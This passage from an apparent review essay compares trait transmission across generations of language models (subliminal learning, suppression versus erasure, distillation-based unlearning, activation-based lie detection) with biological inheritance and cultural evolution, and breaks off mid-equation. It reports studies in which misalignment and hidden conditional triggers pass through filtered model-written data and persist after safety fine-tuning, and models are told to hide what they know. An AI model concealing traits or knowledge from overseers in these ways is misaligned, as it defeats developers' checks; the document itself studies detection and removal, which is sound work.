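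The developer therefore has to know which data to leave out. If a trait is visible in the text, as with goblin metaphors, a filter can search for it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested what happens when the meaning of the text is fixed and only the wording comes from the teacher. The teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano with a favourite animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, several times each. Another model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed any that hinted at the animal. The researchers then trained fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

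Student models whose teacher model preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a teacher with no set preference. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls could have been due to chance.

Then the teachers paraphrased sentences that insulted their favourite animal. The students' preference for that animal still rose, by 18.1 points for dolphins and 12.8 for eagles. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change from the original model, so frequent mentions of dolphins do not explain the result. Softened insults do not explain it either, because a second check found them in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases.

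The study used one small model as both teacher and student, and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals. Still, a filter based on meaning probably could not have caught this. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the model that wrote it. A developer could then discard all text from a suspect model, whatever its subject, but only if there are records of which model wrote it.

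Developers can also make a student less likely to pick up the trait in the first place. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, compared three ways of doing so in models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Rewording the prompts in the training data often failed. Freezing some of the network's layers helped a little, but the student also learned less of what it was meant to learn. The best results came from adding a penalty to the usual training loss:

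$$L = L_{\text{data}} + \lambda(t)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model's probabilities for the next token, $p$ is the student's, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $\lambda(t)$ is the weight of the penalty on that distance at time $t$. The researchers kept $\lambda$ at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then lowered it steadily to zero. For students trained on number lists, the penalty reduced the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2. For students trained on solutions to mathematics problems, it reduced the rise from 3.32 to 0.85, and they kept nearly all of their improvement in mathematics (22.2 points, against 23.0 without the penalty). Penalties concentrated late in training worked less well.

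This method keeps the student close to the base model during training, so it does not protect against a trait the base model already has.

### Training against the trait

The easiest option is to keep the model and train it on examples without the trait. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, show why this tends to stop a behaviour long before it erases the underlying ability. They trained small models on an artificial language with a known grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules. But when a dropped rule appeared earlier in a passage, the models could still interpret it and predict what came next. That ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

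The two losses have different causes. Fine-tuning pushes steadily against using the dropped rules, whereas nothing in particular pushes against understanding them. That knowledge wears away because each batch of examples nudges the weights in slightly random directions. If every step moves a weight by about $\eta$, the learning rate, then $t$ steps in one direction move it by $\eta t$, while $t$ random steps move it by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to travel a distance $d$ is therefore:

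$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{d}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and erasure takes a hundred times as many. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern. Brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate is therefore likely to suppress a trait without erasing it. Luo and colleagues also found that pulling the weights towards their original values could preserve the unused knowledge, which is a drawback for anyone trying to remove it.

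They saw something similar when they took a model that had learned English and French and trained it only on English. It stopped writing French within 100 steps. If they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the model recovered it immediately, but once its internal representations had decayed, it relearned French much more slowly. Enough further training can apparently erase an ability that the model had at first only stopped using.

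In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the commercial model GPT-4o on insecure code, which makes it misaligned, and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to standard test questions. When the prompt resembled the original coding data, it gave them about ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

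The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the bad and harmless examples together from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the code-like prompt. With 90% insecure code, the rate with the code-like prompt was 25.0%. The additional harmless data therefore mainly suppressed the trait on other prompts and hardly weakened it on code-like ones.

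A trait can be silenced without training. Blank and colleagues cancelled the shift in a student model's activations without changing its weights, so the preference would return as soon as they stopped intervening.

A model can also pass on a trait that it is not showing, a possibility that Vo and colleagues' experiment had left open. *Beyond Owls* trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, with no names and no French. A student trained on the lists answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names.

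### Moving the wanted behaviour into fresh weights

If the old weights hold the silent trait, one can try to discard them. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began with a model of 100 million weights trained on equal amounts of English and Korean, and trained an "oracle" of the same design on English alone. They then taught the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text.

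The bilingual model now behaved as if it had lost its Korean. But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned it and the oracle on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language far faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which they had trained from random weights to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

Developers will rarely have an oracle, so the researchers next used ordinary methods to suppress the bilingual model's Korean. The suppressed model relearned Korean quickly. When they distilled the suppressed model into a randomly initialised student, the student kept the English but took much longer to learn Korean, in some cases nearly as long as a model that had never seen any.

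The student's resistance to relearning a removed skill depended on how well that skill had been removed from the teacher. In a second test, researchers tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. One method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another left it with 62% and 6.8%, and that teacher's student resisted relearning less well.

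These results probably differ from those on subliminal learning because these students shared no starting weights with their teachers. A preference might still pass to such students, though, even though the teacher's ability in Korean did not. Lee and colleagues removed only abilities, and they trained students on the teacher's full next-word probabilities, much the same kind of data that carried a preference for bears between unrelated models in Tang, Anand and Paulo's work.

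Training a model from random weights is expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model and then repaired it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$\theta$ is the model's weights and $N$ is a set of random weights. $\alpha$ controls how much of the original weights to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. When $\alpha$ is 0, the model is unchanged, and when both are 1, only random weights remain. More damage made the unwanted ability harder to relearn, but the repair took more computing. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing that retraining required.

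The method worked less well at removing hazardous knowledge from a two-billion-parameter model. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they used too little data to repair the model. The method may also fail to fully remove hidden preferences, because a partly damaged copy still partly matches the teacher.

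### Restored weights and recycled text

A developer can restore an exact copy of an earlier model. Organisms have no equivalent way to return to an ancestor's state, since even a germ cell that clears its methylation still carries the mutations it inherited. But the restored model also lacks everything useful that its successors learned.

Text is much harder to withdraw, because once people publish a model's answers, copies end up in web archives and other companies' training sets, where the original developer can't delete them. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data, but it could do this only for its own models.

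Even a small supply of old text can undo a restart. Suppose each generation retains a fraction $r$ of its predecessor's trait and picks up a further amount $s$ from recycled text:

$$x_{t+1} = r\,x_t + s \qquad\qquad x_\infty = \frac{s}{1-r}$$

With a retention of 0.9 and two percentage points added from old text each generation, a lineage that restarts at zero climbs to 2%, then 3.8%, then 5.4%, and levels off at 20%. Restarting it again repeats the climb. With a retention of 0.5, it would level off at 4%. Real lineages may be less sensitive to small amounts of old text, since Vo and colleagues' students learned almost nothing when the share of owl data was small enough. But the worms that made their own small RNAs recovered their silencing for the same basic reason: the stress had not removed the source of the silencing.

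### How to tell erasure from silence

The simplest way to check whether the trait is gone is to test the model with prompts that resemble the ones it trained on. If the trait appears, it was still present but not expressed. If it doesn't, some other prompt might still bring it out.

Researchers can also test for removal by examining a model's activations. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the police method of showing a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones. Dingeto gave models multiple-choice questions and measured which option their activations marked as correct. In eight models instructed to hide what they knew, this identified the right answer 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% for questions they could not answer. After other researchers' methods for removing knowledge were applied, the rate fell to the level for questions the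 models could not answer.

Dingeto points out that light fine-tuning can bring back some of the removed knowledge, so the apparent erasure may be incomplete. The method also detects factual knowledge, and a preference for owls may not leave the same kind of trace.

Relearning speed is a stricter test, provided there is a control model that never had the trait. The test works better for a language than for a simple preference. Vo and colleagues needed only 90 short answers to create the owl preference, so the control model and a model whose preference had been silenced might both learn it almost at once. A tester would have to use far fewer examples to see a difference.

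The remaining option is to test whether the suspect model can still pass on the trait. The suspect and the control would each write text unrelated to the trait, and a fresh copy of their shared base model would train on each set. If only the suspect's student acquires the trait, the suspect still had it. The control is also essential when probing activations, because Vo and colleagues' probe gave a positive reading even in the lineage that never acquired the preference. The evidence for erasure would be strong if the suspect matched the control in its responses to every prompt, its activations, how fast it relearned the trait, and the traits its students acquired.

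## Whether an inherited trait suits the next generation's conditions

Removing an inherited trait makes sense only if the next generation is better off without it, and some offspring seem to benefit from what their parents pass on. The water flea *Daphnia cucullata* has a crest on its head, called a helmet, that grows to about twice the usual length when the water contains chemicals from predators. In feeding trials, phantom midge larvae caught an average of 1.86 water fleas with ordinary helmets but 0.71 with long ones.

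### Born with a longer helmet

In 1999 biologists published an experiment that separated the effects of a mother's experience from those of her offspring's. They kept some mothers in clean water and others in water with midge chemicals. They then moved some mothers to the other kind of water just after the first eggs entered the brood pouch, when the embryos could not yet detect the chemicals.

Newborn water fleas had longer helmets if their mothers had lived with the chemicals, regardless of the water they developed in. They then partly adjusted to their own surroundings. Those born with long helmets ended with fairly short ones if they grew up in clean water. Those born with short helmets partly caught up if they grew up among the chemicals, but they never matched water fleas whose mothers had also lived with the chemicals. If the daughters of exposed mothers lived in clean water, the grandoffspring's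 helmets were no longer than those of water fleas whose ancestors had never met the chemicals.

The same researchers let caterpillars eat half of each leaf on wild radish plants. New caterpillars gained 20% less weight on the seedlings of these plants than on seedlings of undamaged ones. The damaged plants' seeds were no heavier, so the seedlings' resistance did not come from extra food in the seed.

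Both are examples of transgenerational plasticity, in which the environment of parents or earlier ancestors changes the traits of offspring. Biologists use the term even when the offspring were exposed as eggs or germ cells, which the strict sense of "transgenerational" excludes.

### When to follow a parent

Suppose the world has two states, such as "predators" and "no predators", and stays in the same state from one generation to the next with probability $p$. A parent passes on a trait that suits its own conditions. The offspring can also look for signs of predators itself, and reads them correctly with probability $c$. If it follows its parent, its trait suits its conditions with probability $p$. If it relies on its own reading, the probability is $c$. It should therefore follow its parent when

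$$p > c$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, for example, the parent is the better guide, assuming that both states are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Under those assumptions, an offspring that weighed both sources perfectly would do no better than one that followed only the parent, because it should still follow the parent whenever the two sources disagreed.

A parent can also misjudge its own conditions. If it judges them correctly with probability $a$, offspring that follow it succeed with probability $ap + (1-a)(1-p)$. When $a$ and $p$ are both 0.9, that probability is 0.82, barely better than the 0.8 the offspring achieve on their own.

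Information from further back is worth less. The chance that the world is in the same state as it was $n$ generations ago is

$$\frac{1 + (2p-1)^n}{2}$$

With $p$ at 0.9, the probability that current conditions match a grandparent's is 0.82. It falls to 0.76 for a great-grandparent's and 0.55 after ten generations, which is little better than chance. A response that persists for ten generations could easily do more harm than one that fades after two.

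Biologists rarely know $p$ for the species they study. According to *A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects*, only seven of 58 studies in one review gave or cited data on whether parents' and offspring's conditions were correlated in the wild. *Environmental variation mediates the evolution of anticipatory parental effects* suggests that these conditions may often be uncorrelated, which would explain why clear cases like the water flea are scarce. Colicchio and Herman (2020) are more optimistic in *Empirical patterns of environmental variation favor adaptive transgenerational plasticity*.

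### Do parents really prepare their offspring?

*Weak evidence for anticipatory parental effects in plants and animals* (Uller, Nakagawa and English, 2013) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 58 studies. It tested for anticipatory effects, meaning changes that prepare offspring for the conditions their parents experienced. If these effects occur, offspring should perform better when their conditions match their parents' than when the two differ. The support for this was weak, and the effects were small compared with the direct effects of the offspring's own environment.

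In *Transgenerational effects benefit offspring across diverse environments*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) combined 1,170 effect sizes from 139 experiments. They found that ancestors' experience generally improved offspring performance in both stressful and benign conditions, and called these effects "widespread, strong and persistent". The benefit was strongest in annual plants and invertebrates and almost absent in perennial plants. Vertebrates benefited mostly in benign conditions. The benefit was about as strong in the third generation of offspring as in the first, which is surprising if conditions change at all often.

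Sánchez-Tójar, Lagisz and colleagues (2020), in *The jury is still out regarding the generality of adaptive 'transgenerational' effects*, objected that the literature search, data and analyses were biased. They said few of the studies had actually tested transgenerational effects. That made it hard to distinguish anticipation from condition transfer, in which parents in good or bad condition have offspring in similar condition.

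Suppose offspring of unstressed parents score 10 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones. If stressed parents prepare their young for stress, those young might score 8 in both. If stressed parents just produce weaker young, the scores might be 8 and 4. Tests in good conditions alone would give 10 and 8 in either case, so an experimenter needs all four combinations of parent and offspring conditions, as in the water flea experiment, to tell the two explanations apart.

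Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues said in a 2022 summary of their materials that anticipatory effects exist in some species but are less widespread than people generally believe. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had already replied in *Adaptive transgenerational effects remain significant* (2020) that the critics had overlooked important evolutionary assumptions and that the effects are largely adaptive.

Parents' experience can change their offspring without helping them. MacLeod, Monestier and colleagues (2022), in *Predator-induced transgenerational plasticity in animals*, pooled 441 effects from 49 studies of 29 species, excluding domesticated animals and laboratory strains. They measured each effect as the difference between the offspring of predator-exposed and unexposed parents, divided by the ordinary spread of the trait. The average was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.27), so exposure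 did not shift traits in a consistent direction. Ignoring direction, they estimated a large effect of 1.06. Parents' exposure to predators therefore often changes their young substantially, but it raises some traits and lowers others, and neither number measures whether the young survive better.

It is still unclear whether inherited traits suit the next generation's conditions. *Evolutionary shifts in condition-transfer effects but not anticipatory maternal effects in Trinidadian killifish* reports that evolution has altered condition transfer in these fish but not anticipation. Given the current evidence, it would be unwise to assume, even in animals, that an inherited change usefully prepares the next generation for anything.

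### Information from detection and from selection

*Three epigenetic information channels and their different roles in evolution* (Shea, Pen and Uller, 2011) distinguishes two ways a trait can come to suit its conditions. In a detection-based effect, a parent senses its environment and passes on a matching state. The American bellflower, for example, grows as an annual or a biennial depending on whether its mother grew in shade or in a gap in the trees. In a selection-based effect, organisms pass on whatever state they have, and those whose state happens to suit the environment leave more offspring, so no ancestor has to sense the environment. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic this way, through heritable epigenetic changes. The same chemical mark could be involved in either kind of effect, so we can't tell which one is occurring from the mechanism alone.

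Shea and colleagues compared the two sources of information in a model with two habitats. A fraction $d$ of the young move to the other habitat, and a trait that doesn't suit the habitat reduces fitness by a fraction $s$. If organisms inherit a fixed state, about $d/s$ of them end up with the wrong trait. If they instead sense their habitat when young, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the share is about $d + \varepsilon$. With $d$ at 0.01 and $s$ at 0.2, inheritance leaves about 5% mismatched, while sensing leaves about 11% mismatched if the error rate is 10% and about 3% if it is 2%. Whichever method leaves fewer mismatches spreads through the population. The same comparison applies when mothers sense the habitat and set their offspring's state, which can help if, for example, an adult plant senses its surroundings more accurately than a germinating seed.

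*Two different epigenetic information channels in wild three-spined sticklebacks* (Heckwolf, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) compared DNA methylation in Baltic populations that tolerate different levels of salt. In a two-generation experiment, changing the salinity did not alter methylation at 62% of the sites that differed between populations. Selection may have acted on those marks directly, or the marks may just reflect differences in DNA sequence.

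Model-written text can carry either kind of information. If a teacher looks up who runs a company and writes the answer down, a student trained on that text learns what the teacher detected, which becomes outdated when someone else takes over. If a developer has the teacher write many solutions and keeps those that pass a test, the student learns the result of selection. This goes wrong when the test doesn't match what the student will be used for, as when OpenAI's reward for a playful style also favoured mentions of goblins.

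### Rogers' paradox

Copying others takes little effort, but the copied behaviour may be out of date. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that outdated behaviour can cancel the benefit of copying.

In Rogers' model, the right behaviour changes with probability $u$ in each generation. Some individuals work out the right behaviour themselves, while others copy a random member of the previous generation. Suppose that behaving correctly brings a benefit of 1, working out the behaviour uses up 0.3, copying uses up nothing, and $u$ is 0.05. Those who work it out always net 0.7. When copiers are rare, nearly everyone they copy was right, so they are right about 95% of the time and average 0.95. Copying therefore spreads, but as it does, more copiers copy other copiers and more of what they copy is obsolete. Copying stops spreading when copiers are right only 70% of the time, which happens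 when about 12% of the population still works out the behaviour. Everyone then averages 0.7, the same as if nobody had copied.

Le applies this to lineages of models, in which a model can perfectly copy knowledge that is no longer true. Le distinguishes this from poor copying of knowledge that is still true, which is how some theories explain the loss of skills in small populations.

### Rare words in a fixed world

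Le began with the first kind of loss, using trigram models, which choose each word based on the two before it. The first models trained on text from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each generation trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks, and Le tracked how many words outside the 1,000 most common were still in the training text. After 12 generations with no fresh human text, about 20% of the rare words in the first training text remained for Darwin and 18% for Melville. With 30% fresh text in each generation, 75% and 73% remained.

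Le predicted these losses with neutral drift, treating each text as a random draw of words from the last one, plus the fresh sentences. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, yet it was within three percentage points of the real lineages in every generation and condition. A trigram model evidently loses rare words only because it happens not to write them.

In Le's restarted lineages of the pretrained model OPT-125m on Wikipedia text, 59% of the rare words remained after ten generations of training on the model's own output, compared with the 33% expected from drift. Le suspected that the pretrained weights were restoring lost words, since every generation started from them.

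To test this, Le used abstracts of research papers written after OPT's pretraining and compared lineages restarted from the original weights with continued lineages, both with 30% fresh text. In late generations, the restarted models assigned rare words about 62% of the probability that a model trained only on fresh text assigned them. The continued models assigned them about 44% and were still getting worse. Returning to the original weights therefore protects rare words, even in text that was not in the pretraining data.

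Switching to newer abstracts in each generation made little difference. Newer text adds words that a copy lacks, but it seldom makes the copied text false, and Rogers' paradox arises only when copied information becomes false.

### Facts that go out of date

Le therefore invented 2,000 people, each of whom lived in one of 50 cities. In every generation, a set share of them moved. OPT-125m trained on sentences such as "X lives in Y", partly fresh and partly written by the previous model, and Le then asked it where each person lived. Results for 30% fresh text, averaged over generations 6 to 10, were:

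| People who move each generation | Restarted: correct | Restarted: outdated | Continued: correct | Continued: outdated | Fresh text only: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 0% | 65% | 0% | 55% |
| 5% | 20% | 2% | 55% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 18% | 3% | 50% | 8% | 53% |
| 20% | 15% | 5% | 40% | 14% | 52% |
| 40% | 12% | 8% | 28% | 21% | 53% |

When nobody moves, inherited weights help a great deal. Each model adds facts from its training text to those it already has, and ends up with more than a model trained only on fresh text. This advantage is gone once a tenth of the people move in each generation. When 40% move, the models with inherited weights give three outdated answers for every four correct ones.

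Le compares inherited weights to an individual's memory, which keeps old facts along with current ones. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that inherited weights hold a larger share of outdated facts. At a 40% rate of change, outdated answers make up 43% of the continued models' correct and outdated answers combined, and 40% of the restarted models'. The shares are just as close at lower rates. With 30% fresh text, continued models mostly remember more, both true and false, and they are still correct more often than restarted models at every rate of change.

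### How much a lineage can hold

Le's equation gives the share of knowledge that a lineage holds once losses and gains balance:

$$q^* = \frac{\phi}{1 - (1-\phi)\,\sigma\,(1-u)}$$

The next model learns a fact if the fresh data contain it, which happens with probability $\phi$. Failing that, it learns the fact only if the previous model had learned it, the copied text passes it on (probability $\sigma$), and the fact hasn't changed. Each fact changes between generations with probability $u$. The share of facts that the lineage has learned and that are still true is $q^*$.

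Suppose that $\phi$ is 0.4 and $\sigma$ is 0.8. Fresh data need not be 40% of the text for this, because a small sample can cover many facts. In the Darwin lineages, 30% fresh text supplied 40% of the rare words. If nothing changes, $u$ is 0 and

$$q^* = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.4}{0.52} \approx 0.77$$

If a tenth of the facts change in each generation,

$$q^* = \frac{0.4}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.4}{0.568} \approx 0.70$$

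Outdated answers make up the missing seven points. Le's second equation, for outdated answers, gives about 0.065 with these numbers. The lineage therefore has an answer for 77% of the facts in both worlds, and a developer who checked only whether it had an answer would notice no difference. The restarted lineages in the table behaved much like this. Their correct and outdated answers always add up to between 19% and 22%, however many people moved.

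The equation fitted the continued lineages poorly, because fresh data overwrite old facts in their weights. It also failed for the 200 most-mentioned people, with predictions off by as much as 0.7. Facts about these people barely faded in the static world, so Le could not estimate $\phi$ and $\sigma$ separately. The experiment is simple, with one fact per person, three runs per condition and a model of 125 million weights. Real facts change at very different rates, and many change together.

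### If people ask the model too

Fresh data come from people, but people can ask an AI model instead of finding things out themselves. Le extended Rogers' model to include AI models. If finding things out takes everyone the same effort, people increasingly rely on the AI until asking it is no better than finding out themselves. When that effort is set at 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 70%, and nobody is better off than before it existed. If AI models write 30% of the training text directly, the share of people who must keep finding things out themselves rises from about 12% to 18%.

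The paradox weakens if finding out the answer lowers some people's payoff more than others'. When the reduction was spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, the average payoff was 0.84 with the model and 0.70 without it, and the gains went to people with large reductions. The average rose to 0.93 when people could check an answer for a reduction of only 0.05 and look further only if it was wrong. These results come from equations and simulations, and Le has not tested them on real users.

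### Adaptation or side effect?

Natural selection may have shaped how water fleas respond to predatory midges, because mothers whose young were born prepared for them left more descendants. Nothing has selected the transfer of traits between models for its usefulness to the student. Subliminal learning, for example, can pass on misalignment as well as a preference for owls. The fact that a student has inherited a trait is therefore no evidence that the trait suits the student's users. Condition transfer may be a closer parallel than anticipation, since a defective teacher can produce defective students whatever the students will be used for.

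Developers select training data, but the result depends on where their criterion gets its information. Le had OPT-125m write twice as much text as needed and kept the half that the model rated most probable. After ten generations, 5% of the rare words remained, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The filter favored text that resembled what the model already wrote. A filter that compared each answer with the current facts would bring in outside information, as a water flea does when it detects predators in its own water. Le has not yet tried such a filter on these lineages.

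The rule for following a parent still applies to models, because it depends only on probabilities, not on how the copying arose. A student that learns the name of a company's chief executive from its teacher's text is right if the teacher was right and nobody has replaced that person since. If a current source is more likely to be right than the teacher's answer, the student should follow that source.

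## Whether transmitted traits build up over generations

An odd habit or outdated fact that passes from model to model is a small problem unless each generation adds to it. People use "accumulation" to mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

A trait can be amplified over generations, as when each new model mentions goblins more often than the last. Separate traits can also add up, so that a later model mentions goblins, has a gender bias and is good at counting letters, though none of these traits depends on the others. Or change can be cumulative, with each generation building on the last one's improvements, as people have done with tools. Borg and colleagues call cumulative traditions "tall", and a large collection of separate traditions "wide".

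The number of traits a lineage can accumulate depends on how reliably it keeps the ones it has. Suppose each generation gains one new trait and keeps each older one with probability $f$. The average number of traits then levels off at $1/(1-f)$, which is 2 if $f$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. In a continued lineage, traits can accumulate for a while, as skills did in Gilestro's unmerged models.

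### The ratchet

In 1999 the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. Someone invents a crude tool and others copy it, perhaps for many generations, until someone improves it. People then copy the improved version.

Mesoudi and Thornton's *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (2018) lists four core requirements for cultural evolution to be cumulative: an individual's behaviour changes, others learn the new behaviour, the change improves performance, and the sequence repeats so that performance keeps rising. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, but this is not cumulative because no later meerkat improves on the behaviour.

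Homing pigeons do meet all four requirements. In one experiment, a pigeon learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 more times with an inexperienced partner. The researchers then replaced the more experienced bird with a new one and repeated this for five "generations". The routes ended up shorter than those of single birds or fixed pairs that had flown just as often.

Pigeons, though, have only one best route to find and can't improve on it. Mesoudi and Thornton think that human success depends on additional features that no other species has yet shown. In human culture, later steps depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Traditions branch and recombine, people find new uses for old inventions, and inventions create new problems to solve, as cars did for tyre makers. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* similarly distinguishes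 refining a technique from learning to exploit a new natural phenomenon.

Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland used a mathematical model in 2012 to argue that this kind of build-up depends more on copying fidelity than on how often people invent things. For example, if a technique has 20 steps that depend on each other and a learner gets each one right with probability 0.95, the chance of getting all of them right is only 36%. At 0.99 it is 82%. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on social learning kept it under a wide range of conditions if fidelity was above 0.85. Populations that began with almost no social learning needed a fidelity close to 1.

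But high fidelity may not be the only way for traits to build up over generations. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, chains of people can improve a design without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions.

### Skill loss on an island

Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, worked out how far choosing whom to copy can make up for copying badly. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Their skills follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its peak lies $\alpha$ below the expert's skill, and $\beta$ measures its spread. With $N$ learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

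$$\Delta \bar{z} = -\alpha + \beta\,(0.577 + \ln N)$$

Henrich derived this from the Price equation. The selection term is $\beta \ln N$, the advantage of the best learner over the average one. The rest, $-\alpha + 0.577\beta$, is what the average learner loses in copying. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, which comes from the shape of the Gumbel curve.) For example, if $\beta$ is 1:

| Number of learners | Change per generation, easy skill ($\alpha = 5$) | Change per generation, hard skill ($\alpha = 8$) |
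|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.9 | +0.9 |
| 1,000 | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −4.4 | −7.4 |

If the population falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the easy skill keeps improving while the hard one starts to disappear. Henrich thought this had happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, and people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Tasmanians stopped making bone tools about 3,500 years ago, although their stone tools improved slightly.

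Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both Henrich's model and his example. The model's result depends on everyone copying the most skilled person, but children in small societies seem to learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learned only from a parent, or copied whatever was most common, population size had no effect on skill. Henrich had found that learning from parents only slows the change, but that holds only if some people still copy the most skilled person.

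Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanian islanders are known to have given up. These were easier to make than the woven baskets and bark canoes that they continued to produce. Of eight studies that tested population size alongside other explanations, six found that it had no effect. Mark Collard has published findings on both sides of the question. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that the larger ones had richer and more complex toolkits. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which paper planes flew farther over time when people could learn from one predecessor but not when they could learn from two or four, perhaps because there was too much to remember.

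The critics may well be right about Tasmania, but their main objection has less force for AI models, because a developer can score a thousand answers and train only on the best. $N$ is then the number of candidate answers. A student model that trains on everything one predecessor wrote is closer to the bottom row of the table, where even the easy skill declines.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

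Traits can also keep building up only if new variants remain possible. The evolutionary theorists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry distinguished limited heredity, in which a system can pass on only a few states, from unlimited heredity, in which the number of possible states is practically endless. A gene that is either active or silent has two states, so if silence is useful and spreads to every individual, switching that gene on or off can bring no further improvement. A stretch of DNA only 100 units long has $4^{100}$ possible sequences, or about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$, so there is nearly always another variant to try.

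Each epigenetic mark is simple, but a thousand methylation sites that cells could set independently would have $2^{1000}$ possible patterns. Still, improvements could build up only if cells copied those patterns faithfully and different patterns had usefully different effects. Charlesworth and colleagues doubt that most sites matter at all.

Like other language, the text that models write has an unlimited range, but it is harder to tell whether hidden traits do too. A preference for owls that works as a constant push on a model's activations can get stronger or weaker, but it is hard to see how a later generation could build on it. However, the teacher models in *Beyond Owls* passed on letter-counting and a rule about when to answer in French, which are more complicated than a preference that only varies in strength. Hidden transmission may therefore carry quite elaborate traits, though passing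 on a skill doesn't show that later generations can improve it.

### Seven traits and three kinds of training

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of amplification so far. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. The researchers tested seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious faith in luck, hopelessness, flattery, misanthropy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misalignment. They did not test every trait with every kind of training.

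Each run began with an open model from the Qwen 3 or Llama 3 family, fine-tuned on a small set of examples that showed the trait. That model wrote new data, the next model trained on it, and so on. GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if the score in round four or later was at least 15 points above the first trained model's score.

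In the supervised version, the models answered people's questions about everyday dilemmas, and each round restarted from the original weights. Traits mostly faded or held steady, but faith in luck grew when the researchers began with 24 examples and used 30 or 40 answers per round. When they began with 26 examples instead, the score fell almost to zero by round six. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly level and lasted at least 20 rounds in some lineages.

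The researchers then tried to reproduce the amplification. They kept the first trained model and all settings the same, changing only the random seeds for the later rounds. Faith in luck grew in none of ten repeats, and flattery grew in five of ten. When they also retrained the first model, no repeat showed the original growth. Thirty answers is a very small sample, and chance differences between samples of that size can strengthen a trait as well as weaken it.

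In the second method, models wrote free-form documents to imitate how model-written text might enter pre-training. Each round again restarted from the original weights. Only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In the examples Roe and colleagues highlight, misalignment and bliss grew with 30 documents per round but not with 50. Chance probably does not fully explain these increases, because some of them recurred after the researchers changed the learning rate or the number of examples per training step.

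### When preferences push in one direction

The third method was direct preference optimisation, or DPO. The training program gets pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the other. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\kappa\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

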